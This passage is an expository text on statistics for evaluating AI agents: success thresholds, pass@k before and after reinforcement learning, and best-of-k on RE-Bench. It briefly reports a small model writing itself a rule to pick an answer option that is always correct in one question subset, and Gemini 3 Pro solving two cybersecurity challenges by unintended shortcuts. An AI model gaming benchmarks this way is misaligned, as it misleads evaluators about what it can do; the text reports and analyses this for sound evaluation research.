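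In one *DetourBench* experiment, a useful view of the records was available in both arms, but only one arm's prompt had a sentence naming it. Four models attempted each of 40 problems three times per arm, and the sentence raised the success rate from about 40% to 81%. Comparing efficiency across all successful trials mixes two effects, because the sentence probably let agents solve harder problems as well as take shorter routes. *DetourBench* therefore also compares the 176 pairs of trials, out of 480, in which the same model solved the same problem in both arms. Efficiency in these pairs was 0.763 with the sentence and 0.637 without it, a difference of 0.126 (95% interval 0.099 to 0.156).

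This is good evidence that the sentence shortens routes on problems that agents can solve either way. But the comparison leaves out more than half of the successes in the arm with the sentence, including every trial that would have failed without it. The pairing of trials is also arbitrary, because the first attempt in one arm has no connection to the first attempt in the other. Averaging by problem avoids treating the pairs as independent evidence, and on that measure the sentence helped on 23 of the 31 problems that had at least one such pair.

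### A change, a change beyond noise and a success

Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, separate three events that reports of improvement often run together. They tested written instructions, more elaborate scaffolds and larger budgets with four models on nine benchmarks, in about 720,000 trials. For a given task, let Y(c) be the score under the original configuration and Y(a) the score with the intervention:

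- The score improves if Y(a) − Y(c) > 0.
- It improves beyond noise if Y(a) − Y(c) > δ, where δ is the 95th percentile of the absolute difference between two trials of an unchanged configuration.
- The agent succeeds if Y(a) ≥ τ, the benchmark's success threshold.

An agent's score can improve by more than noise without the agent succeeding, and the reverse can also happen. On a simulated aircraft-inspection benchmark, the score is the share of fields that the agent fills in correctly, and success requires all of them. An agent that improves from 40% to 90% still fails, even though the improvement may be far beyond noise. When success means passing a threshold, an agent that moves from just below it to just above it succeeds, but a rerun could reverse the change.

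The second criterion is hard to meet on pass-or-fail tasks. If more than 5% of unchanged repeats disagree, the 95th percentile of the difference is 1, and no single change from fail to pass can exceed it. This is true of any task with a success probability between about 3% and 97%. For these tasks, the developer has to compare averages over several trials, using a δ calculated for averages over the same number of trials.

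Jin and colleagues recommend setting δ before looking at the effects of the interventions, but they did not calculate it for any of their benchmarks, so their counts of improved tasks include improvements that may be noise. Their intervals for average effects account for the choice of tasks but do not show which individual tasks really changed.

The study also has a case in which overall accuracy rose even though the agent became worse at most of the questions. In a set of 124 multiple-choice mathematics questions, one answer option appears in 53 questions and is correct every time. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote itself instructions based on its earlier trials, including a rule to choose that option. Its accuracy rose from 11.2% to 71.5% on those 53 questions and fell from 52.7% to 43.7% on the other 71, which raised its overall accuracy from about 35% to 56%. With the same instructions,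 Claude Sonnet 5 gained 6.6 percentage points on the first group and lost 4.9 on the second, so its overall accuracy barely changed.

### Choosing the threshold

The verdict on the invented intervention depends on where the threshold lies:

| Success threshold | Successes without | Successes with |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 5 |
| 65 | 7 | 4 |
| 70 | 4 | 4 |
| 80 | 1 | 4 |
| 90 | 0 | 4 |

The intervention halves the number of successes at a threshold of 60, makes no difference at 70 and quadruples the number at 80.

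Ye and colleagues checked how much the threshold matters on *Claw-Eval*, a benchmark of 300 tasks that include office workflows, video and document analysis, and conversations with simulated clients. They ran each task three times and counted a score of 0.75 or more as a pass. They then ranked 14 models by the share of tasks passed all three times, and repeated the ranking at other thresholds. Kendall's correlation compares two rankings by taking the share of model pairs in the same order and subtracting the share in the opposite order. With 14 models there are 91 pairs, so the correlations translate into approximate numbers of reversed pairs:

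| Threshold | Correlation with the ranking at 0.75 | Reversed pairs (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 9 |
| 0.65 | 0.87 | 6 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.93 | 3 |
| 0.85 | 0.82 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 12 |

The ranking is fairly stable near 0.75, but a user who needs nearly perfect work would order about one pair in eight differently.

A change in the scoring formula can move the threshold without anyone intending it. On *Claw-Eval*, a trial's score is

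safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

where safety is 0 if the agent takes a forbidden action, and robustness measures recovery from injected errors. The main tests injected no errors, so every trial got full marks for robustness. A safe trial therefore passed if its completion score was at least (0.75 − 0.2)/0.8, or 0.69. With equal weights of 0.5, a completion score of 0.5 would have been enough. When Ye and colleagues recalculated the scores on the office-workflow tasks with equal weights, the ranking by passes had a correlation of 0.78 with the original, while the ranking by mean score had a correlation of 0.93.

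Two models can also rank in opposite orders by mean score and by number of passes. On the 101 tasks with video, documents or images, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 40 at least once and 16 every time, compared with 37 and 15 for Kimi K2.5. But Kimi had the higher mean score, 50.2 to Gemini's 45.7, evidently because it earned more partial credit on work that fell short of 0.75. Gemini's lead was only three tasks passed at least once and one task passed every time, so it is weak evidence that Gemini is the better choice even for users who need a pass.

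A threshold matters less if few scores lie near it. Wiedmann and colleagues varied the margin by which a trial must beat a trivial answer, from half the usual value to double. The failure rate on the redshift task stayed between 53.4% and 54.1%. On RNA folding, where nearly every answer scores slightly above zero, removing the margin cut the failure rate from 8.7% to 0.2%.

The definition of a correct answer can matter even more than a numerical threshold. Jin and colleagues tested a scaffold that told agents to give a short answer in a standard format. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several supplied paragraphs, exact matches with the reference answer rose from 12% to 59%. When the researchers instead counted any response of up to 100 tokens that contained the correct answer, the rate fell from 77% to 74%. The scaffold taught the agents to present answers in the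 expected form but did not make more of them correct, so the exact-match gain isn't evidence of better reasoning. That gain can still be the relevant result if a program that reads the answers needs the exact form.

### Which statistic to use

The success rate is the right measure if work below the threshold is worthless and all work above it is worth about the same. A patch that fails a required test can't go into the product, even if it nearly passes. In the invented example, a customer who pays a fixed price for any result of 80 or more, and nothing otherwise, should want the intervention if more trials confirm the effect.

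The median suits a user who will run the agent once and wants to know what to expect, because half of the trials do at least that well. It is also useful when the order of the scores is meaningful but the distances between them are not. The median doesn't show how bad the lowest scores are, so a user for whom a bad result would be serious also needs to see those scores. In the invented example, half of the trials with the intervention score below 60, compared with none without it.

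The mean is the right summary when results add up over many trials, as money does. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending-machine business with a starting balance of $500. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of about $2,218, but its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. Someone who owned hundreds of these machines could plan with the mean, because good and bad runs would average out. The owner of a single machine would care more about how often the business collapses, but five runs are too few to establish that rate.

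As with the Atari scores, a few extreme results can dominate the mean, so the mean depends on how the evaluator treats them. Wiedmann and colleagues excluded seven of the 1,647 finished redshift trials because their R² was below about −7.5. Including them would have lowered the mean from −0.11 to −0.14 or lower, while barely affecting the median or the success rate. Whether to exclude them depends on what they represent, and for a user, any of those seven sets of predictions would have been a real failure.

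### Why the choice comes first

A developer who chooses a statistic after seeing the results can pick the one that looks best. If an intervention has no effect and the developer runs three independent tests at the 5% level, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. The success rate, mean and median of the same trials are correlated, so testing all three gives a chance below 14% but still above 5%. Trying several thresholds, or deciding afterwards whether unfinished trials count as zero, raises it further.

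Evaluators should therefore write down one main statistic before the first trial, along with the success threshold, the score for unfinished trials, the rule for extreme scores and the number of trials. They can report other statistics as secondary results. A fall in the median is worth reporting even if the main statistic is the success rate, since it may reveal a drawback nobody anticipated.

Developers need the same discipline when an agent uses a score to improve its work. In *Reward Engine*, Feng and colleagues describe a system that writes its own tests for an office task and uses them to revise and select the agent's work. The tests stay fixed during each round. A revision replaces the original only if it ranks higher and fails no test that the original passed, which is meant to stop gains on some requirements from hiding losses on others. The benchmark's own grader then scores the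 result, and the system never receives those scores. The share of tasks passed in all three runs rose from 45.0% to 54.0% on one benchmark and from 78.4% to 83.7% on another. Each round uses many more model calls than a single trial, so without a comparison with an equal budget, these gains do not show that the method uses the budget better than simpler alternatives.

The choice of tasks can also bias a comparison. *DetourBench* selected 20 of its 25 main tasks after seeing how models performed, keeping tasks on which the models differed in success or efficiency. The paper acknowledges that its results show that such differences exist, but not how common they are.

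Publishing the score of every trial makes a questionable choice easier to detect. Readers can then recalculate the success rate at their own threshold, as Ye and colleagues did for *Claw-Eval*, and check whether the median moved the other way.

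## At least one success in k attempts: reinforcement learning and pass@k

Training can also raise one summary of an agent's results while lowering another. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to compare several language models before and after reinforcement learning. The models were far more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt after this training, but the versions from before it solved more problems when given hundreds of attempts at each. Researchers have argued since then about whether such training teaches a model anything new.

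### Origins in code generation

Pass@k grew out of research on automatic programming. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that turns line-by-line descriptions of C++ programs into code. Its first-choice translation worked for about a quarter of the programs. When the system could compile and test up to 100 candidates, the success rate rose to 44.7%. They called this the "success rate at B", where B is the budget of trials. The trials were not independent, because the system tried the most probable candidates first and used compiler errors to guide the search.

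*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, by Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), gave pass@k its present form by switching to independent samples. It introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each (a unit test checks a function's output on a particular input). The researchers wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on much of the public code on GitHub, which contains solutions to many existing exercises. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

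The best temperature depended on k. For one of the smaller Codex models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the samples worse on average but more varied, which helps when k is large because only one sample has to work.

### The estimator and its bias

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and its trials are independent. All k trials fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so pass@k for that task is

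1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Running k trials and recording whether any of them succeeded estimates this correctly on average, but the estimate is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead run a larger number of trials, m, count the successes, c, and calculate

1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k trials that contain only failures. With 3 successes in 10 trials and k = 5, there are 252 possible sets of five, and 21 of them consist only of failures. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917.

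This estimator is unbiased because all five trials in any given set fail with probability (1 − p)⁵, and averaging over all 252 sets reduces the noise without changing the expected value. If p is 0.3, the estimate for one task has a standard deviation of 21 percentage points with ten trials, compared with 37 for a single set of five.

Putting the observed success rate into the first formula gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.832, but this method underestimates pass@k on average. It is equivalent to drawing five of the ten recorded trials with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn several times. Five new trials would be more varied and more likely to include a success. With a true p of 0.3, pass@5 is 83.2%, but the method's estimates average 76.0% over many sets of ten trials.

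When p is 0.3 and three of ten trials succeed, the shortcut is exactly right and the unbiased estimator is too high. But an evaluator who repeats the ten trials will often get other counts. With one success, the unbiased estimate is 0.50 and the shortcut gives 0.41, both far too low. Under the shortcut, sets with more than three successes can't raise the average enough to offset these low estimates, because no estimate can exceed 1. The unbiased estimator offsets them by giving higher values in the middle of the range, including at three successes.

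Chen and colleagues found that the shortcut's bias remains noticeable even when m is more than five times k. The bias shrinks as m grows, so a model can appear to improve only because its developers ran more trials.

### Trained models fall behind at large k

Yue and colleagues studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, a program checks the answer against the known solution, and training makes the kinds of response that earned a reward more likely. Each trial in the study is one sampled response. The models were not agents, because they had no tools and answered in a single response.

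For mathematics, the researchers compared trained versions of Qwen2.5 (with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and LLaMA-3.1-8B with their base models, which had only been pretrained. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, which has school-level word problems, to the 30 questions of AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition. Each model gave between 128 and 1,024 responses to every question. The researchers also tested programming and image-based mathematics, but the starting models for those tests had already had some fine-tuning.

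In all three areas, the trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

Yue and colleagues give exact scores for a separate experiment, in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 questions from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems. They tested it on 821 other questions from the same collection and on MATH500, which is easier:

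| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 450 steps, pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test had nearly tripled, while pass@256 had fallen by 5.2 points, or about 43 questions. But most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, over which pass@256 fell by only about seven questions. At that point, the model was even slightly ahead of the base model on MATH500.

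The paper also compares six training algorithms. At k = 256, all six trained models scored slightly above the base model on MATH500, and three of the six did on the Omni-MATH test. So the paper's statement that base models "consistently" overtake trained ones is too strong for k = 256. The evidence that coverage shrinks is stronger for long training and for larger k on hard benchmarks.

On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. If each of the four questions that only one model solved had been equally likely to be solved by either, the same model would have solved all four one time in eight. This comparison is weak evidence by itself, and the case for a real effect depends on the same pattern appearing across many models and benchmarks.

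### How the curves can cross

Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of success on each of 100 tasks. Its pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@64 is 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or 99.9%. Suppose a trained model always solves 40 of the tasks and never solves the other 60, so its pass@k is 40% for every k. The base model overtakes it at k = 5, with a pass@5 of 41%.

Taking a task from 10% to 100% adds 90 points to that task's pass@1 but only 0.1 to its pass@64. Taking a task from 10% to zero costs 10 points of pass@1 and 99.9 points of pass@64. For a given pass@1, pass@k is therefore highest when the agent has the same chance on every task and lowest when it always or never succeeds. (This is also why evaluators have to calculate pass@k for each task before averaging. Putting the trained model's overall success rate of 40% into the formula would give a pass@64 of nearly 100%.)

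Yue and colleagues saw a milder version of this on Minerva. After training, more questions had a success rate near 100% or at zero, and fewer had a low rate such as 10% or 20%.

The training method helps explain why the hardest questions gain so little. Most of these models were trained with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each question. It compares each response's reward with the group's average, then makes the above-average responses more likely and the others less likely. If every response fails, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that question.

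The chance that a group of eight attempts contains at least one success is pass@8. It is 94% for a question the model solves 30% of the time, but 8% for one it solves 1% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this argument against standard training and proposes a curriculum, a planned order of training tasks, to get past the base model's limits. Larger groups should also help, since a group of 32 would contain a success on the 1% question about 27% of the time. When Yue and colleagues raised the group size from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly at large k, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

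Training also makes a model's responses less varied. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. This improved its pass@k slightly but did not close the gap, so the lower variety explains only part of the loss.

### Ability or lucky guesses

A large k may reward guessing. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random each time would have a pass@1024 of 64%. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a base model that often reaches plausible numbers by bad reasoning could get many problems right by luck.

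Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model and the trained model each solved 25 such questions. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23.

For AIME 2024, the researchers first removed 12 questions that the model could sometimes answer correctly without any reasoning. On the hardest remaining questions, the base model had valid solutions to five of the six they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. Guessing therefore can't explain all of the base model's successes, although this is a very small sample. Guessing is a less likely explanation for the programming results, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

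In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked the reasoning on a much larger scale. They used the same estimator but counted a response as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. A smaller language model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning in each response several times, and the researchers checked some of its judgments on difficult problems by hand.

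They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a trained version on five mathematics benchmarks. By ordinary pass@k, the base model overtook the trained one as k grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. When they also required correct reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every k up to 1,024. AIME 2025 is the better test of the two because the competition took place after the base model's training cutoff. Training made little difference on MATH500 and AMC23 and none on Minerva.

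The main weakness of this result is its reliance on the judge. If the judge wrongly rejected valid but untidy reasoning, that could have created the trained model's lead, since base models often write less orderly solutions. Leniency is unlikely to have created the lead, because it would mostly help the model that guesses more. The result also comes mainly from one pair of models. It shows that ordinary pass@k can overstate a base model's ability on hard questions with short answers, but it does not explain the same crossover in programming.

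Wen and colleagues also argue mathematically that rewarding correct answers encourages correct reasoning. Let α be the chance of a correct answer after correct reasoning, and β the chance after flawed reasoning. If α is greater than β, responses with correct reasoning receive more than the group's average reward, so GRPO makes them more likely. The argument applies only to groups that contain both successes and failures, so it doesn't cover questions that the base model never solves, which matter most for judging whether training adds new abilities.

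### Longer and broader training

Another possible explanation is that the models had not been trained for long enough, or on enough kinds of problem. Wen and colleagues describe two papers whose results suggest this. AceReason-Nemotron reported statistically significant gains in pass@k for k up to 1,024, with a lasting lead on a programming benchmark. ProRL, which used unusually long training, reported new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss of coverage as measured by pass@k. It suggested that earlier experiments had often used a single subject and stopped before the model could explore.

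The number of steps can't be the whole explanation, because pass@256 fell steadily as Yue and colleagues trained for longer. Their experiment used 2,000 questions from one collection, so the result is consistent with the variety of tasks mattering more than the length of training. Testing this would require training the same base model for the same number of steps on a narrow set of tasks and, separately, on a broad one.

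Training a base model on the written solutions of a much stronger model, a method called distillation, can also increase its coverage. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model had a higher pass@k than the base model at every k they tested. This suggests that pass@k can detect new abilities, and that the flat or falling curves after reinforcement learning are not just a defect of the measure.

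### Agents that use tools

Yue and colleagues suggested that training might expand a model's abilities if the model could act in an environment and learn from the results. Three studies from 2026 test this on agents, and their findings are mixed.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool. The main test used 100 questions that need two searches in sequence, for example to find a film's director and then the director's nationality. An agent with only one search can't look up both facts, however often it tries, so they varied both the number of trials and the number of rounds of tool use in each trial.

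The result was the reverse of the one in mathematics. With up to five rounds, the agent's pass@1 fell slightly after reinforcement learning, from 36.3% to 33.5%, while its pass@64 rose from 77% to 81%. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the training expanded what the agent can do.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The lead at k = 64 comes from five questions that only the trained agent solved and one that only the original agent solved, and six fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 22% of the time. On 100 mathematics questions without tools, where the researchers expected no effect, there were three gains and three losses. A second set of 100 search questions also had five gains and one loss. Combining the two search sets gives stronger evidence, because a split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. But an agent that solves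 a question 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64 trials, so the original agent may have been able to solve some of the "new" questions.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a more consistent advantage. The trained agents stayed ahead of the base models as k increased on all four benchmarks, which involved programming with test feedback, calling software functions, querying databases and crossing a simulated frozen lake.

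The trained agent's lead depended on how many turns the agents could take. With k fixed at 8, the lead shrank when the limit was tight, and on some tasks it reversed. Zhu and colleagues traced this to the trained agent's strength in recovering from errors, which takes enough turns to correct them. When they inserted a wrong action and let the agents continue, the trained agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the frozen lake, compared with 38.6% for the base model. On the programming tasks, the figures were 38.5% and 22.9%. But when both started from the same ordinary point in a task, the trained agent chose the better next action less than half the time.

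Milletarì and Kundu's results are closer to the original finding. They compared a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 business tasks. Training raised pass@1 in all five business areas, by 3.9 to 14.5 points. At k = 5 and k = 20, the overall differences were no longer statistically significant. Milletarì and Kundu interpret this to mean that training made the agent more dependable on tasks it could already solve.

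The three studies show that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce the crossover. They differ in their models, tasks and training, so they don't establish which of these determines whether it occurs.

### Neither a forecast nor a ceiling

Yue and colleagues treat the base model's pass@256 as an approximate upper bound on the pass@1 that reinforcement learning can achieve. Milletarì and Kundu disagree, arguing that pass@k "neither predicts nor bounds" performance after training because it describes only repeated sampling from the current model.

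Pass@k doesn't reliably predict performance after training, because a high value doesn't ensure that training will turn occasional successes into regular ones. In the Omni-MATH experiment, the base model solved 69% of the test questions at least once in 256 attempts, but 450 steps of training raised pass@1 only to 28%. Pass@k also doesn't set an upper limit on performance after training, because a task with no successes in 256 trials may still have a small chance of success that training can increase.

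Whether a model "can" solve a task also depends on the k that the evaluator chooses, so a fixed boundary on its abilities is difficult to defend. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution. They consider 128 or 1,024 attempts realistic, which is reasonable for short answers but less so for agents whose trials take hours.

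Their other evidence for a boundary is that the trained model's responses to two AIME questions were plausible under the base model, as measured by perplexity. Perplexity averages over tokens, so a long response can score well and still be very unlikely as a whole. Zhu and colleagues found that a trained agent's individual actions were fairly typical of the base model, but that the trained agent was about e²²⁸ (10⁹⁹) times as likely as the base model to produce its complete successful transcripts. That ratio exaggerates the difference in ability, since many other transcripts would also solve the task. Still, a base model that could plausibly take each of the right steps may almost never take them all in one attempt.

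### When pass@k answers a practical question

Yue and colleagues say that they use pass@k to study the limits of reasoning and not to assess practical usefulness. For a user, pass@k is the success rate only if something can pick out the successful attempt. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters with an improved version of Codex on HumanEval:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One sample | 37.7% |
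| 100 samples, choosing the one the model finds most probable per token | 44.5% |
| 100 samples, choosing one that passes the tests | 77.5% |

Choosing between samples gained 39.8 points with the benchmark's own tests and 6.8 points without them. A programmer who wants a single suggestion from an autocomplete tool usually has no tests for code that hasn't been written yet, so the 77.5% is a poor guide to what that programmer will get.

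Real checkers also make mistakes, and retrying gives them more opportunities. Suppose an agent solves a task 5% of the time, and a checker accepts every correct solution but also 5% of the wrong ones. If the agent keeps trying until the checker accepts something, the probability that the accepted solution is correct is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.51

Pass@64 for this task is 96%, but the user ends up with a correct solution only about half the time, and further attempts would not help. Kulal and colleagues built this problem into their evaluation by letting their system check candidates only against public tests and requiring the program it submitted to pass hidden tests as well. For tasks with graded scores, the corresponding measure is best-of-k, which also depends on a reliable way to choose among attempts.

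Even with a perfect checker, the relevant k is the number of attempts the user can realistically run. In most of the comparisons by Yue and colleagues, the base model's pass@k matched the trained model's only when k reached the tens or hundreds. Someone who would stop after five attempts should usually choose the trained model, even if the base model scores higher at k = 256.

Pass@k is also suitable only when failed attempts do no harm. An agent with a 10% chance of success fails nine times on average before it first succeeds. That may be acceptable for a software patch, because the tests reject the bad versions before anyone uses them. An agent that transfers money or deletes database records may do damage each time it fails, and a later success won't necessarily undo it. Zhu and colleagues raise the same concern about agents that have learned to recover from errors, since some errors can't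 be undone. For such work, a user needs to know how often the first attempt succeeds, or how often all k attempts succeed (pass^k).

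## The best of several attempts: AI agents and human experts on RE-Bench

In November 2024, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, compared agents with human experts on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks. Each task provides a starting solution to improve, for example by making a training script run faster. METR compared the two groups using best-of-k, the expected highest score among k trials.

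Wijk and colleagues (2024), who built the benchmark for METR, collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts and compared them with agents built on models from that year. The winner depended on the total time that each side had for a task:

| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored about four times as high as the humans |
| 8 hours | The humans were narrowly ahead |
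| 32 hours | The humans scored about twice as high as the best agent |

The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the human experts, which helped them most when time was short. The experts gained more from extra time.

### From the starting solution to the reference

The seven tasks have different units, so Wijk and colleagues converted each result to a common scale:

(score − starting solution's score) / (reference solution's score − starting solution's score)

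The starting solution gets 0, and a strong solution that an expert prepared in advance gets 1. A score of 1 is a much higher standard here than in the Atari research, where it meant the score of an average human player. Only 24% of the experts' attempts reached it in eight hours, and 18% scored zero.

A larger ratio between scores on this scale can correspond to a smaller difference in points. As a hypothetical example, if agents scored 0.4 and humans 0.1 at two hours, and humans scored 1.2 and agents 0.6 at 32 hours, the scores would match the published ratios. The agents' fourfold lead would then be 0.3 points, while the humans' twofold lead would be 0.6 points.

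The choice of units also affects the score. *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), Google DeepMind's summary of its tests of that model, reports that the model cut a training script's running time from 300 seconds to 47 on one RE-Bench task. The human reference solution takes 94 seconds. The summary describes this result as double the baseline score, which is the ratio of the two solutions' running times (94/47). Applying the formula above to the seconds gives (300 − 47)/(300 − 94), or 1.23. Applying it to the logarithms of the seconds, which treats each halving of the time as equal progress, gives 1.60.

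### Dividing a time budget into attempts

A budget of 32 hours allows four attempts of eight hours, sixteen of two hours or 64 of half an hour. The human attempts all lasted eight hours, so the 32-hour human result is the best of four attempts. The two-hour human result must come from the first two hours of a longer attempt, when the person expected to have six more. Someone who knew the limit was two hours might have worked differently and submitted something better by then.

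Shorter attempts give the agent more chances but less time to use each one. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of k attempts is

μ + eₖσ

where μ is the mean score of one attempt, σ is the standard deviation, and eₖ is the expected highest of k draws from a standard normal distribution. This multiplier is 1.03 for four attempts and 1.77 for sixteen. If σ stays the same, replacing four eight-hour attempts with sixteen two-hour attempts therefore pays off as long as the mean falls by less than 0.74σ. Restarting suits an agent that makes most of its progress early and then gets stuck. An agent that keeps improving for eight hours would lose too much.

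The best division can differ between agents. An evaluator who tries several divisions and reports the highest result gives the agent an advantage, much like a developer who picks a success threshold after seeing the scores. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the division using separate tasks.

### Estimating the best of k

As with pass@k, the estimate is less noisy if the evaluator runs a larger number of attempts, m, and averages the highest score over every possible set of k. There is no need to list the sets. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and call the i-th score x₍ᵢ₎. It is the highest in a set if the other k − 1 members all come from the i − 1 scores below it, which can happen in C(i − 1, k − 1) ways. The estimate is therefore

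Σ x₍ᵢ₎ C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(m, k)

with the sum running from i = k to m. If the scores are only 0 or 1, this becomes the unbiased estimator of pass@k.

Suppose an agent scores 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 in five attempts. There are ten possible pairs. The top score is the higher one in four of them, 0.6 in three, 0.2 in two and 0 in one, so the best of two is

(4 × 1.0 + 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 0.62

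The median of the five scores is 0.2 and the mean is 0.36. A second agent that always scores 0.4 has the higher median and mean, but it gains nothing from retries:

| Attempts (k) | Variable agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

A change that makes an agent's scores more variable can raise its best-of-k score without improving its average attempt. The last row is the least reliable because, when k equals m, there is only one possible set of attempts and the estimate is the highest score observed.

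This estimator is unbiased, but it isn't always the most accurate. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compares it with two alternatives. One draws the k scores with replacement, like the biased shortcut for pass@k. The other also allows repeats but counts the sets differently. For the variable agent above, these alternatives give estimates of 0.57 and 0.53 for the best of two, both lower than the unbiased 0.62.

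In a simulation with 30 scores, the unbiased estimator had the highest variance, and drawing with replacement had the smallest average squared error. Dodge and colleagues then took two text classifiers whose ranking was clear from 100 training runs each, and repeatedly compared them on samples of 15 to 30 runs. The unbiased estimator picked the wrong classifier more often than either alternative. Dodge and colleagues recommend drawing with replacement.

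That test puts the unbiased estimator at a disadvantage because it set k equal to the number of runs. The methods nearly agree when there are many more runs than k. The alternatives are biased downward mainly for variable agents (the steady agent gets 0.4 under all three methods), so the bias may not cancel out in a comparison. When agents differ in consistency, it seems safer to compare them using the unbiased estimator, with several times as many runs as k.

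### Whether the agent can see its score

In most RE-Bench tasks, the agent can run the scoring program as it works, so a simple script could select the highest-scoring solution from several attempts. The exception is the Scaling Law Experiment, where the agent uses small experiments to predict good settings for a much larger training run. The agent doesn't see its score on this task, so it can't use scores to choose between sixteen predictions.

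Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) handles this by using two statistics. The company ran five of the seven tasks, leaving out two that need internet access, and gave the agent a 32-hour budget per task, split into sixteen two-hour attempts. It took the highest of the sixteen scores on four tasks and the mean on the Scaling Law Experiment. For the variable agent above, hiding the score would reduce the result of two attempts from 0.62 to 0.36, so this rule can make a large difference. The rule is sensible because both statistics estimate what a user with that budget would get. But the average over the five tasks then combines four best scores with one mean, and a high score is harder to achieve on the Scaling Law Experiment than on the other tasks.

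Choosing the attempt with the best visible score overstates its performance if the measurement is noisy. Suppose sixteen programs are equally fast and each timing has a random error of 2%. The best timing will make its program look about 3.5% faster than it is (1.77 × 2%). Timing the chosen program again removes this bias.

Taking the best attempt also favours attempts that score well in ways the task's designers didn't intend. In its cybersecurity tests, Google DeepMind counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest. It solved two of these through an unintended shortcut. Experts read the transcripts and concluded that the model could probably have solved both challenges properly, so the company counted them. A single shortcut can decide the maximum, though it would have little effect on a mean over many attempts, so someone needs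 to read the winning transcript.

### Whether humans should get the same retries

METR did give the humans retries at 32 hours, by taking the best of four attempts. Since 61 people made the 71 attempts, those four nearly always came from different people, while the agent's attempts all came from the same model.

Taking the best of four experts' results raises the human result because experts differ in skill. If each attempt independently had the overall 24% chance of matching the reference solution, at least one of four attempts would match it 67% of the time. Four fresh attempts by one person would probably vary less.

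However, an expert with 32 hours would remember what had failed on the first day and continue from their best solution so far, and might well beat the best of four experts who each started from scratch. Agents could also carry notes from one attempt to the next, but then the attempts would not be independent and the best-of-k formula would not apply.

Giving agents and people attempts of equal length can also be unfair, because half an hour is long enough for an agent to test several ideas, but a person may spend most of it reading the task. Which comparison is fair depends on the decision it is meant to inform. An employer choosing between four contractors and an agent with 32 hours would want the comparison METR made. An employer deciding whether an agent can replace one engineer on a long project would do better to compare single long attempts and include the cost, since an hour of an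 expert's time and an hour of an agent's computing can have very different prices.

### One extreme run

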